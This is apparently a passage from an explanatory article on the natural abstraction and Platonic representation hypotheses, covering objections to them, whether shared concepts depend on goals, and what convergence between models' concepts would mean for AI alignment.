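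Another problem is that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the system is described by their two positions, the side is redundant information, because either position reveals it. Physicists could equally describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and then only the centre of mass reveals the side. Wentworth has replied that physical interactions are local, which favours describing the world one small region at a time. That is plausible for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the regions would be for promises or money.

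The telephone theorem also concerns the limit of infinite distance, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone in the same room but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely avoids this problem because it requires only two parts of the world and allows for approximation. It still assumes that both minds divide the world into the same two parts, and it does not cover encoding.

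Chan, Lang and Jenner were also concerned about the lack of experiments. Wentworth describes the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and in 2021 he planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment. Almost two years later there had been no major test. Research on the Platonic hypothesis, by contrast, has produced plenty of measurements, but its theory covers few of the models measured.

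### Do abstractions depend on goals?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts because the minds are alike, and that the world contributes little. Its main example is a game in which a player moves around a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels and flips them. One player scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and another for a white rim around a black central square. Both see the same grid and must keep their programs short. The first would probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre".

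A player with unlimited memory might not need any such concepts, because it could store the right action for each pixel separately. The post concludes that two systems must have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals before we can expect their concepts to match. With that many conditions, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepts that the environments must be similar but rejects the condition on goals. He says one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find capable, general-purpose systems that have different goals and don't converge. Narrow or weak systems may each use only some of the natural abstractions, but a system that pursues varied goals needs nearly all of them, because reasoning without them takes far too much computation or data.

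Restricting the natural abstraction hypothesis to general systems answers the pixel game, where neither player needs general abilities. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because defenders can say that systems that fail to converge aren't general enough. The Platonic hypothesis has the same weakness, because Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems. Wentworth's version does make one prediction about weaker systems, that their concepts should come from the same discrete set. Finding a continuous range of slightly different concepts would count against it.

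*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position: systems that learn under similar conditions often converge on the same concepts, but the agreement may disappear when the architecture or the training changes. It compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Octopuses, which have no backbone, live in the same seas but look very different. This claim is weaker than Wentworth's but explains most of the existing evidence equally well.

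### What convergence would mean for AI alignment

Alignment here means getting AI systems to do what people want. People care about things like their families, other people and trees, not the positions of atoms. To give an AI system a goal in these terms, someone has to specify what the terms refer to, which is much easier if the system already has approximately the same concepts. Researchers could then look for a concept inside the system, check whether the system's plans involve that concept, and perhaps direct the system towards it. In the most favourable case that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe, human values would themselves be a natural abstraction, so most advanced systems would learn them.

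The Platonic hypothesis would help in a different way. If models share a geometry, tools for reading or steering one model might work on others, as McCann's steering vectors did between small transformers. Fabian Gröger, who led the chance-corrected reanalysis, said in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* that models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and that this matters for alignment. His caution is sensible even if the evidence against global convergence is disputed, because a translation between models that works for common facts may fail on the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

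Agreement on ordinary examples can also break down when a system optimises for a concept. Image classifiers and people usually agree about which photographs show an apple, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier label the apple a toaster while people still see an apple. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. To make a cloud look like a mountain, for example, the attack added a dark outline and turned the white areas into snow. A network trained on ordinary images could therefore learn the human-like concept, but standard training had not produced it.

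The same could happen with moral concepts. A model's idea of "good" might match ours in every conversation so far but differ from ours once a powerful system tries to bring about as much good as possible. Similarity scores are weak evidence against this, because they are computed on typical photographs and sentences, and scores between vision and language models mostly reflect coarse categories. A more relevant test would search for the inputs on which two models' concepts disagree most.

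Sharing human concepts, even perfectly, would not give an AI system human values. A fraudster may understand a victim's interests very well and still act against them. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this point about people, who have the concepts of egoism and altruism without being completely egoistic or altruistic. Convergence could help people find the concept of human welfare inside an AI system, but training would still have to make the system care about human welfare.
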